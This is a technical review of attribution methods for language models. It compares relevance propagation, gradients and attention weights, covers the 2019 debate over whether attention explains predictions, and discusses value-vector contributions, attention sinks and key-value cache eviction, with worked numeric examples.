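The choice of replacement also affects the results. When padding tokens were used instead of zero vectors, a Scope came first or tied for first in all 12 settings, but the methods were almost indistinguishable on Gemma 1B. Removal tests of this kind depend only on the order of the scores, so a little noise can hurt a method that spreads importance over many words, as *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out.

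### Relevance propagation

A related family of methods, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the output score itself among the inputs, working backward one layer at a time. In a linear layer, unit $j$ has the value $z_j=\sum_i z_i w_{ij}$, and each input $i$ receives the share $z_i w_{ij}/z_j$ of that unit's relevance. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the words' scores add up to the output. Scores from integrated gradients also add up this way, but that method requires a baseline and a path.

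Gradient times input follows the same rule in linear layers. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that it fails to preserve the total in two parts of a transformer, the attention layers and layer normalization. A simplified normalization that divides a vector by its length shows why. At the input (3, 4), the first output is 3/5 = 0.6. Its gradient is (0.128, −0.096), so gradient times input gives 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to 0 rather than 0.6. Treating the length as a constant 5 changes the gradient to (0.2, 0) and the scores to 0.6 and 0.

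Ali and colleagues hold the normalization factors and attention weights constant throughout the model, then compute gradient times input as usual. The method takes one forward and one backward pass. A later variant, AttnLRP, also passes relevance through the attention weights. When two quantities are multiplied, such as an attention weight and a value vector, AttnLRP assigns half of the relevance to each.

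A drawback of this equal split is that the scores depend on which two numbers the network multiplies first, although the function is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The table also shows the other methods, with zero as the baseline.

| Method | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Total |
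|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Equal split, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal split, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

No method's scores could both match leave-one-out here and add up to the output. A correct total therefore doesn't guarantee that the scores reflect the effect of removing each word.

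In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested the methods by using them to explain why a model preferred the singular or plural form of a verb. They used about 29,000 natural sentences and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
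|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation, constant attention weights | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Gradient norm | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The gradient norm tied for first place on BERT, which fits the results of Bastings and colleagues, but it was barely better than chance on Llama. Yet Semantic Scope, also a gradient norm, did well on the same Llama model in the removal test. Arras and colleagues tested whether a score finds the one word that should determine a grammatical choice. The removal test zeroes up to a fifth of the tokens, which can also lower a word's probability by disrupting the model in general. A score that ranks attention sinks highly could therefore do well in the removal test and still fail the grammatical one. The two studies also compute gradient times input differently. Arras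 and colleagues used the dot product, while Liu and colleagues multiplied the gradient and embedding entry by entry and took the norm, which prevents positive and negative terms from canceling.

More recent results also favor propagation over plain gradients. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compared methods on 60 language model failures, using a perturbation test in which fewer tokens is better. AttnLRP averaged 1.7 tokens, the version with constant attention weights 2.0, and plain gradients 3.7. Integrated gradients can still be useful for scoring attention heads and other components inside a language model, rather than words. On an addition task in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), they scored 1.20, about the same as AttnLRP at 1.19, while gradient times input scored 0.14.

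AttnLRP doesn't always beat the simpler version, which treats attention weights as constant. You and colleagues measured the correlation of each method's scores with leave-one-out in BERT. On short film reviews, the average was 0.52 for the simpler version, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On long reviews, the averages were 0.26, 0.25 and 0.00, in the same order. But when they removed words cumulatively from long reviews, both propagation methods separated important from unimportant words better than leave-one-out did. This is possible because leave-one-out can miss words that duplicate each other.

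You et al. also switched between the two versions one layer at a time. Holding the attention weights constant improved agreement with leave-one-out mostly in the middle and later layers. They suspect that AttnLRP's softmax rule causes the weaker agreement, because it relies on a local slope and can miss the large effect of removing a word entirely.

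## Do attention weights show which words drive a prediction?

The argument for using attention weights as importance scores is that an attention layer outputs a weighted sum of vectors, and the rest of the model uses only that sum. A vector with a larger weight makes up more of the sum, so the words with the largest weights should be the ones that drove the prediction.

In 2019 several researchers tested this argument on a kind of text classifier that was common at the time. Those models read the text with a bidirectional LSTM, which produces one vector, or state, $h_i$ at each position, and then apply a single attention layer. Each position has one weight $\alpha_i$ for the whole text. In a two-class task the output score is

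$$s=w\cdot\sum_i\alpha_ih_i+b$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, rearrange this formula, which works because the weights add up to 1:

$$s=\sum_i\alpha_is_i,\qquad s_i=w\cdot h_i+b$$

Here $s_i$ is the score the model would give if all the weight were on position $i$, so the output is a weighted average of the scores of the individual states. Setting one weight to zero, and rescaling the others so that they add up to 1 again, lowers the output by

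$$\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(s_i-s)$$

A state's effect on the output depends on its attention weight and on how far its own score is from the output. A state whose score equals the output can have a weight of 0.9 and make no difference.

Here are two invented models with the same attention weights and the same output for "I hate this film":

| | I | hate | this | film | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
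| Attention weight | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | – |
| State scores without an encoder | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| State scores after an encoder | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 3.00 |

In the first model, removing the state at "hate" lowers the output from 3 to 0 and the probability of "negative" from 95% to 50%. In the second, the output falls only to 2.85, and the probability stays at about 95%. Putting all the weight on "I" would have the same result.

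The word "hate" may still be decisive in the second model. The state at "I" probably scores 2.85 because the encoder carried information from "hate" into it, and deleting "hate" would change all four states. The original argument therefore has two gaps, because an attention weight doesn't include the state's score and the state at one word can hold information from other words.

### Attention compared with gradients

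In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They trained models on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

For the first test they used Kendall's rank correlation, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. Their gradient measure was the absolute value of the derivative of the output with respect to a word's entry in the input. This equals the absolute value of gradient times input, because changing the entry scales the word's embedding. The table gives each measure's average correlation with the attention weights, or a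 range where the average differs between the two classes. In the models without an encoder, each embedding passes through a small layer separately.

| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Gradient, no encoder | Leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
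| Hospital summaries, type of anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they took these gradients, because they wanted to know how the output responds to a word while the model gives it the weight shown in a heat map. This leaves out any effect a word has by shifting attention to or from other words. It also makes gradient scores and attention weights agree to some extent in the models without an encoder, where the gradient score is then the attention weight times a factor that depends only on the word. But it can't explain the low correlations in the LSTM models, because leave-one-out lets the attention weights change and gave similar results.

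Kendall's correlation can be low because most words don't matter and their order is random, as Jain and Wallace acknowledged. Suppose only 10 words matter in a newsgroup post of 115 words, the average length. Then 83% of all pairs consist of two words that don't matter. If two measures order those pairs at random, their correlation will be only about 0.17 even if they agree on every other pair. Jain and Wallace replied that this noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out. Yet on all tasks but one, those two agreed much better with each other than either did with attention.

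The choice of statistic still makes a large difference. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) uses Pearson correlation, which depends mostly on the few words with large scores. In similar LSTM models, it reports average correlations between attention and gradients of 0.71 on SST, 0.80 on IMDb and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups, but only 0.16 on the questions that need two facts. In simple classification, attention therefore seems to pick out many of the same top words as gradients but to be a poor guide to the order of the rest.

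### Permuted and adversarial weights

For their second test, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output probabilities. In one negative film review, the model put a high weight on "waste" and gave the review a 1% probability of being positive. The median change from shuffling was 0.6 percentage points. The change was also small for many other texts, including some where one word had a very large weight, so nearly equal weights don't fully explain the small changes.

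One exception was a model that detected diabetes in hospital summaries. Shuffling its attention weights changed the output a lot for patients who had the disease. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are near-certain signs of diabetes, and that the prediction depends on giving those words enough weight.

They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights $\alpha$ while leaving the output $\hat y$ almost unchanged:

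$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\hat y(\tilde\alpha)-\hat y(\alpha)|\le\varepsilon$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that ranges from 0 to about 0.69. For classification, $\varepsilon$ was 0.01. The full method searches for several such sets of weights at once and makes them differ from one another. The search often got close to the maximum divergence. In the review above, it moved the weight from "waste" to "was" and the output stayed at 1%.

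Adversarial weights can exist even when the original weights are a good guide to which words matter. Their existence therefore doesn't support Jain and Wallace's conclusion that a heat map of the original weights is misleading because "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible. Take "dreadful, boring film" in a model without an encoder, with state scores of 5, 5 and 0 and weights of 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40. The output is 3. Swapping the first two weights also gives 3, but the trained model depends much more on "dreadful" than on "boring". Removing the state for "dreadful" and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 lowers the output by 2.44, while doing the same for "boring" lowers it by 0.11.

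Random shuffles are better evidence, because a typical shuffle leaves the output unchanged only if most of the states have similar scores or the probability is too close to 0 or 1 to move.

### Removing states in order of weight

At about the same time, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently asked a narrower question in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, which was whether the weights at least rank the states correctly by importance. They set weights to zero in trained models, rescaled the rest and checked whether the predicted class changed. The models sorted questions into ten topics or predicted the ratings of film, product and business reviews. Some had one attention layer over all the words. Others first combined words into sentence vectors, and for these the tests changed the attention weights on whole sentences.

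In the sentence-based models with recurrent encoders, Serrano and Smith compared removing the item with the highest weight to removing a random one. Neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. In about 8% to 12%, the decision changed only when the top item was removed. The top item also usually had the larger effect on the output probabilities, and when it didn't, its weight was mostly close to that of the random item. So the weights carry some information about importance, but even when the top item's weight was 0.4 higher than the random item's, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

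If removing one sentence doesn't change the decision, that isn't strong evidence against attention, since several sentences may point to the same topic. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one by one, starting with the highest weight, until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. They compared attention with three other rankings: a random order, the derivative of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and that derivative multiplied by the weight.

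Ranking by attention usually did better than random order but often did worse than ranking by the derivative. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, for more than half of the texts, the derivative found a smaller set of items that changed the decision than attention did. In all 16, the derivative found the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as attention did. This may be because, in the two-class formula, the derivative of $s$ with respect to $\alpha_i$ ranks the states by $s_i$, which the attention weight does not include.

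The results depended heavily on the type of encoder. With recurrent encoders and attention over all words, a surprisingly large share of a text's states had to be removed before the decision changed. Decisions changed much sooner with convolutional encoders, which mix each word only with its close neighbors. They changed sooner still with no encoder, and attention then ranked the words about as well as the derivative or better. Removing the encoder made the weights more readable but lowered accuracy by three to six percentage points in these models.

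### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding that attention correlates poorly with gradients and leave-one-out, but objected to the experiments with permuted and adversarial weights. They ran four experiments of their own on the classification tasks, and the table gives F1 scores from two of them. The context-free classifier replaces the LSTM with a small layer that processes each word separately, so it has no information about a word's neighbors.

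| Model and source of its weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM trained with equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Context-free, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Context-free, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Context-free, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
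| Context-free, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

An LSTM trained with the same weight on every state did nearly as well as one with learned attention on some tasks. It scored 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups, against 0.942 with learned attention, and 0.960 on AG News, a set of news articles, against 0.964. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that such tasks can't show whether attention explains anything, because the models don't need it, and dropped both datasets from their later experiments. One of the two had the lowest correlations in the table above.

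A model can learn to use attention weights on a task that it could also have learned without them, so the argument does not show that the trained models ignored their weights. Tutek and Šnajder tested trained models directly by replacing their attention weights with equal ones. On 20 Newsgroups, the F1 score fell by 9.8 percentage points with one common type of attention and by 35.2 with another.

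Retraining the same model with a different random seed can change its attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models per task, each with a different seed, to see how much variation is normal. On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable. On the diabetes task, they varied widely for patients without the disease, so the very different adversarial weights that Jain and Wallace had found there look less remarkable.

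**Trained adversaries.** Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any attention layer would produce them. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, which leaves 179 weights to adjust and a single output to preserve. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a complete second model to match the first model's outputs while producing different weights, by minimizing

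$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

on every text. The subscripts $a$ and $b$ stand for the adversary and the original model, TVD is the difference between their output probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets how much the difference in weights counts.

This is harder, but it often works. On IMDb, one adversary reached an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, while its outputs differed from the original model's by only 0.022 on average and its F1 score was 0.905. But on the diabetes task, F1 had dropped from 0.775 to 0.690 by the time the divergence reached 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that attention weights are easy to manipulate in most of these tasks, though less so than the text-by-text search suggested. The IMDb result seems to me to support Jain and Wallace more strongly than the reply's title implies.

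But a trained adversary is a different model with different states, so its attention weights don't show that the original model's weights were an inaccurate guide to which words drove that model's predictions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's last experiment tests whether attention weights are meaningful outside the model that produced them, by using them in a context-free classifier. On all four tasks, the classifier did better with the LSTM's weights than with equal weights or weights it had learned itself. On IMDb, its F1 score was 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with adversarial weights. The adversarial weights did worse than the LSTM's on every task except anemia, where they worked as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that the adversarial weights for anemia were closer to the original weights, and that a few telling words probably decide the task.

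These results are good evidence that learned attention tends to favor words that are useful for the task. They are weaker evidence about which words the LSTM relied on, because they show the weights helping a new classifier. The LSTM's weights also depend on the whole text, so they may give the new classifier some of the information the LSTM extracted from context. That would help explain why the new classifier, which has no other access to context, matched the LSTM's score of 0.902 on IMDb.

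Part of the dispute was about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can provide one explanation among several, and that a plausible one is enough for some purposes. But an explanation of which words drove a prediction has to be faithful to the model's computation, and they agreed that the adversarial results should make researchers cautious about using attention for this.

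### Exact results for a single layer

The 2019 studies were experimental. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived formulas for a small classifier with one attention layer directly over the word embeddings. There is no encoder, so each weight really does belong to a word. With a single attention head, and with $s_i$ now standing for the score of the value vector at position $i$, the gradient with respect to that word's embedding is

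$$g_i=\alpha_i\left(u+\frac{s_i-s}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,r\right)$$

Moving an embedding along $u$ raises the word's own score, and moving it along $r$ raises its attention weight. Jain and Wallace held attention fixed, so they measured only the first term. Increasing a word's attention weight raises the output only if the word's score is above the current average, the same condition as in the removal formula.

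The weight $\alpha_i$ multiplies the whole gradient, so some correlation between the two is to be expected in this model. Lopardo and colleagues warn that this may not hold in deeper ones. They also derived an approximation for LIME, the method based on altered copies of a text. For long texts without repeated words, the LIME score of word $i$ is about

$$\frac32\left(\alpha_is_i-\alpha_i's_i'\right)$$

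where $\alpha_i'$ and $s_i'$ are the weight and score at that position when a token for unknown words fills the whole text. If the classifier gives a word's value vector a score of zero, the first term vanishes however large the attention weight is.

Both formulas can give negative scores, while attention weights are never negative. In an example review from Lopardo and colleagues, only attention ranked "popular" first, ahead of "questionable". LIME and gradient times input marked the negative contribution with a negative score.

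Training can still lead a single attention layer to give more weight to the relevant words. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) studies a task in which only a few tokens carry the signal for the label. After two gradient steps, the vector that determines the attention weights already partly aligns with that signal, and the alignment improves with more training data. This fits the good results for attention in models without an encoder.

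### Words and encoded states

In a model with an encoder, attention weights can show which encoder states matter to a prediction without showing which words matter. For example, the IMDb adversary's weights gave an F1 score of 0.905 when applied to its own states but 0.700 when applied to separate words, so its encoder must have moved useful information to the positions with high weights.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, tested whether states with higher attention weights are more informative about the prediction. They grouped the states by rank, with the highest-weighted state from each text in the first group, the second highest in the next, and so on. For each group, they estimated the mutual information between the states alone and the output, which measures how much knowing the state reduces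 uncertainty about the prediction. They then compared the groups' ranking by weight with their ranking by mutual information, using a rank correlation that counts the highest weights most.

For a bidirectional LSTM with additive attention, the type used in most of the 2019 experiments, the average correlation was 0.92. For dot-product attention, the type used in transformers, it was 0.45 across all encoders. Adversarial training lowered the correlation by at most 0.09, so even in adversarially trained models, the weights tracked the informative states. These figures are averages over a dataset, so they don't guarantee a correct ranking in any one text. Wen and colleagues also note that their analysis doesn't connect the states to the input words.

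Mohankumar and colleagues measured how similar the states within a text are, by averaging the cosine similarity between each state and the mean of all the states. In ordinary LSTMs the result was between 0.43 and 0.77, while vectors with random directions scored between 0.02 and 0.30. If all the states point in nearly the same direction, any set of weights produces nearly the same average. The value for 20 Newsgroups was among the highest, at 0.77. (Similar directions don't settle the matter, though, since a classifier can depend on the small differences that remain.)

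They also found that punctuation received 28.6% of the attention on Yelp reviews, though it made up only 11% of the tokens. These weights could accurately describe the model, even though a reader would find them implausible. The state at a full stop can contain a summary of the sentence before it, and a heat map then assigns the weight of that summary to the full stop.

Training can make the states more distinct. When Mohankumar and colleagues added a penalty for similar states, the share of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews fell to 3.1%, and accuracy barely changed, from 95.6% to 95.4%. Shuffling the weights changed the outputs much more than before, and the weights' correlation with gradients rose on every dataset but one. Annotators preferred the new heat maps for 72% of the Yelp reviews, but this is evidence only that the maps are plausible. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and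 Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) goes further in that direction by including the attention weights themselves in the training loss, but rewarding weights for matching human judgment does not in itself make them more faithful.

Tutek and Šnajder examined the state scores $s_i$ directly. In their example from an ordinary LSTM, most states gave nearly the same probability on their own as the whole text did, much like the second model in the table for "I hate this film". Their most effective remedy on several tasks was to penalize the squared distance between each state and the embedding of its word. On SST, shuffling the attention weights lowered the F1 score by 5.0 percentage points in an ordinary model and by 18.0 points in a model trained with the penalty. The penalty lowered the F1 score with unshuffled weights only from 84.2 to 83.5. The weights clearly matter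 more to the output of the penalized model, although this doesn't prove that they rank the words correctly.

In a preliminary experiment on IMDb, Tutek and Šnajder found that a model's performance depended less on its learned attention weights when more LSTM layers mixed information between words. They stacked one to three LSTM layers below the attention layer and replaced the learned weights with equal ones. This lowered F1 by 10.0 points with one layer, 3.1 with two and 1.2 with three.

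## What must be added to attention weights to measure a word's contribution?

An attention weight doesn't account for the vector it multiplies or for how the layers below have already mixed information from different words. These omissions weaken the argument for attention weights more in transformers than in the LSTM classifiers of 2019, because transformers stack a dozen or more attention layers.

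To fill the first gap, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite what an attention head does. The usual description is that the head averages the value vectors and then multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$. Both steps are linear, so the multiplication can just as well come first:

$$o_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j,\qquad v_j=(x_jW_V+b_V)\,W_O$$

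Here $x_j$ is the vector that enters the layer at position $j$, $W_V$ and $b_V$ are learned, and $v_j$ is the value vector with the output matrix already applied. In a layer with several heads, the attention output is the sum of the heads' outputs. The formula is exact, so position $j$ adds the vector $\alpha_{ij}v_j$ to position $i$. That vector must still be turned into a number, which can be done in more than one way.

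In an example with invented weights and value vectors, one attention head at the last position of the text "I hate films" outputs (0.23, 0.10), the sum of the three weighted value vectors.

| | I | hate | films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Value vector | (0.1, 0) | (2, 0) | (−0.5, 1) |
| Weighted vector | (0.08, 0) | (0.20, 0) | (−0.05, 0.10) |
| Length of weighted vector | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
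| Contribution weight | 0.29 | 0.73 | −0.02 |

By attention weight, "I" comes first. By length it comes last, and by contribution weight, which also takes direction into account, it comes second.

### The length of the value vectors

Kobayashi and colleagues used the length of the weighted vector, $\alpha_{ij}\lVert v_j\rVert$, to re-examine a puzzle about BERT. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads assign large attention weights to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, but that changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. One guess was that heads attend to the separator when they have nothing useful to add.

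The lengths support that guess. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and compared attention weights with the lengths of the value vectors. For the separator, the rank correlation was −0.69, so heads that attended to it more tended to have shorter vectors for it. The correlation was −0.34 for the special token at the start and −0.25 for commas and periods. When they multiplied weight by length, all of these tokens contributed little.

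For all other tokens, the correlation was only −0.06. The lengths of their value vectors typically differ by only about 22% of the average within a head, whereas attention weights can easily differ by a factor of ten. Multiplying the weights by length will therefore often leave the top of the ranking unchanged among ordinary words.

Length tends to be greater for rare words than for common ones. Kobayashi and colleagues averaged length and attention weight over all heads and compared each with the word's frequency rank, where rank 1 is the most common word. The correlation with rank was 0.75 for length and 0.06 for attention weight. Without special tokens and punctuation, the figures were 0.69 and 0.28, so the weights also favor rare words a little. BERT's middle-layer embeddings are about equally long for common and rare words, so the difference in those layers must come mostly from the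 value and output matrices. Because length varies with word frequency, a length-based score partly reflects how informative a word is in general, and it can undervalue words like "not".

Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a model to translate German into English and, for each English word, picked out the German word with the highest score. The pairs chosen by vector length matched pairs marked by people better than those chosen by attention weight. This comparison measures agreement with people, though a model that ignored the right German word would have trouble translating correctly.

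### Direction

Two long vectors can cancel each other, and a length can't show it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each weighted vector reaches in the direction of the output:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{o_i\cdot\alpha_{ij}v_j}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2}=\alpha_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cdot\cos(o_i,v_j)$$

The first form shows that the contributions at a position add up to 1, because the weighted vectors add up to $o_i$. The second form splits each contribution into attention weight, relative length and direction. In the main version, $o_i$ is the combined output of all heads, so a head that adds little to that output is assigned a small share of the total.

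In the example, "hate" gets $0.20\times0.23/0.0629=0.73$. "Films" gets −0.02 because its vector points slightly away from the output. But "films" supplies everything in the output's second dimension, so it would be the only word that mattered if the later layers used only that dimension. A contribution weight describes a word's share in one layer's output vector but, unlike a gradient, contains no information about what the rest of the model does with that vector.

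The removal tests are nevertheless encouraging. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on math word problems and educational web pages. They scored each token by its average contribution to the positions that can attend to it, then set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer. They measured the change in perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the text. This procedure is a version of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They ignored the sign of the contribution weights, so a token that opposed the output counted as much as one that supported it.

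On the math problems, contribution weights did best in all four models at every removal rate. Attention weights did worst, and attention times length came in between. The largest improvement came from adding direction. The order was much the same on web pages, with a partial exception in DeepSeek-7B. On question-answering tasks, Llama also kept its accuracy longer when the tokens to zero were chosen by contribution weight.

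A regression in the same paper fits this. For tokens after the first, attention weight alone accounted for 45% of the variance in contribution weights, attention times length for 58%, and attention times direction for 83%. (These figures describe what drives the measure, and the removal tests are the evidence that the measure is any good.)

However, the main test never removed attention sinks, such as the first token. Cunningham and Muça Cirone excluded every token whose vector was nearly parallel to the start token's, reasoning that deleting sinks does damage unrelated to meaning. In a supplementary test that allowed sinks to be removed, zeroing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse at once, while zeroing those with the largest contribution weights did more gradual damage.

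They interpret the collapse as a failure of attention weights, which rank sinks as if they were important content. But a larger loss counts as a better result in a comprehensiveness test, so attention weights did better. Sinks also cause a problem among the lowest-ranked tokens. Most of the measures ranked Qwen3-8B's several sinks low, and the model got worse early when those tokens were zeroed. So the claim that contribution weights are more faithful holds for tokens with content, but not for everything the models depend on.

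### Attention sinks

In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 71% of the attention on average and accounted for 14% of the attention output. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, it received 63% of the attention and accounted for 24% of the output.

The common explanation, which *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces to work from 2023, is that attention weights have to add up to 1, so a head must put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. In a model that processes text from left to right, the first token is the only one that every position can attend to, so it becomes the default.

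*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key and value vectors are both much shorter than those of other tokens. A short key would normally mean low attention, but this one points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which makes up for its length. An attention head can therefore default to the first token, putting most of its weight on a value vector that adds almost nothing.

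On this account a sink is passive, but Cunningham and Muça Cirone disagree. They found that the first token's value vectors point slightly away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the other tokens' value vectors have a cosine of about 0.2 with each other. Many small attention weights on irrelevant words would therefore add up to a drift in one direction, and the sink would cancel part of it. Perplexity rose steadily as they shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas shrinking the value vector of a passive sink should have made little difference.

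That experiment is the best evidence for active suppression, but some of the damage may have had another cause. The first token can attend only to itself, so shrinking its value vector probably also changed the first token's own vector in later layers.

A further argument for suppression is weaker. Cunningham and Muça Cirone approximate the length of a head's output by

$$\lVert o\rVert^2\approx\alpha^2\lVert v_1\rVert^2+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma+(1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2$$

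where $\alpha$ is the weight on the sink, $\kappa$ is the typical length of the other tokens' combined value vector, and $\gamma$ is its dot product with the sink's value vector $v_1$. They observed that the output is shortest when $\alpha$ is well below 1, and they attribute this to $\gamma$ being negative. But suppose $\lVert v_1\rVert=0.2$ and $\kappa=1$. With a cosine of −0.2, the formula puts the minimum at $\alpha=0.93$. With vectors at right angles, which don't oppose each other at all, it is at 0.96. A minimum below 1 is therefore to be expected either way.

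Both accounts may be right about different heads. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, studied image models and found two kinds of sink that look identical in a map of attention weights. In one kind, mostly in the early and middle layers, the value vector had less than a fifth of the normal length. Setting that vector to zero changed the final representations very little, but replacing it with an ordinary value vector, or blocking attention to the sink, was disruptive. In the other kind, mostly in deeper layers, the value vector had a normal length and the head added nearly the same vector to every position, which Fesser and colleagues describe as broadcasting shared information. Removing that contribution did matter. No study has yet settled the question for language models by sorting heads this way, though *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*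 (2025) also treats sinks in these models as useful, particularly with long texts.

Models also differ in how much they depend on their sinks. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* cites results on models that generate text by repeatedly filling in masked words. In those models, the sinks move during generation, and masking the strongest ones causes only minor losses.

### Discarding tokens from the cache

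Importance scores can also help engineers save memory. A language model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the text, and engineers can shrink it by discarding the entries with the lowest scores. Measuring how well the model works afterward is a removal test of the score.

A widely used score, called H2O, is the total attention that a token has received from later positions. Its value-aware version, as *DepthKV* (2026) describes it, multiplies that total by the length of the token's value vector:

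$$S_j=\lVert v_j\rVert\sum_{i\ge j}\alpha_{ij}$$

Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, compared H2O with the value-aware score on 16 long-text tasks, using a seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and discarding half the cache. The value-aware score did better on 12 tasks. Across all 16, the model averaged 32.7 with the full cache, 31.8 with H2O and 32.2 with the value-aware score, so adding length recovered about half of the loss. The value-aware score also beat H2O on 12 tasks with another model, Vicuna. Adding length to a score based only on recent attention improved results on 13 tasks with Llama 2 and 14 with Vicuna.

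Later methods refine the same idea. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) includes the output matrix in the score, because attention weights add up to 1 in every head, even one that hardly affects the layer's output. This puts scores from different heads on one scale, so heads with influential tokens can keep more of them. *SelKV* (2026) also uses value vectors, but keeps a token if any one head ranks it highly enough, because averaging over heads could lose a token that is critical to a single head.

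The value-aware score ranks attention sinks low because their value vectors are tiny, but discarding these tokens severely degrades the model's performance. Guo and colleagues therefore keep the first few tokens whatever their score.

The example of "I hate films" shows what goes wrong. Setting the value vector of "I" to zero changes the output from (0.23, 0.10) to (0.15, 0.10), a small change. Discarding "I" from the cache also removes its attention weight of 0.8. The other two weights have to add up to 1 by themselves, so they rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and the output becomes (0.75, 0.50). It is now 3.6 times as long as before. In general, discarding position $j$ changes the output by

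$$\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-\alpha_{ij}}\,(o_i-v_j)$$

which is the vector form of the removal formula for the 2019 classifiers. The length of this change is 0.66 for "I", 0.20 for "hate" and 0.13 for "films". The attention weights had "I" in first place all along.

A token thus affects a head both through the vector it adds and through the attention it takes away from other tokens. Value-weighted attention and contribution weights measure only the vector. They show what a sink adds better than the raw weight does, but the raw weight is a better guide to the effect of discarding the sink.

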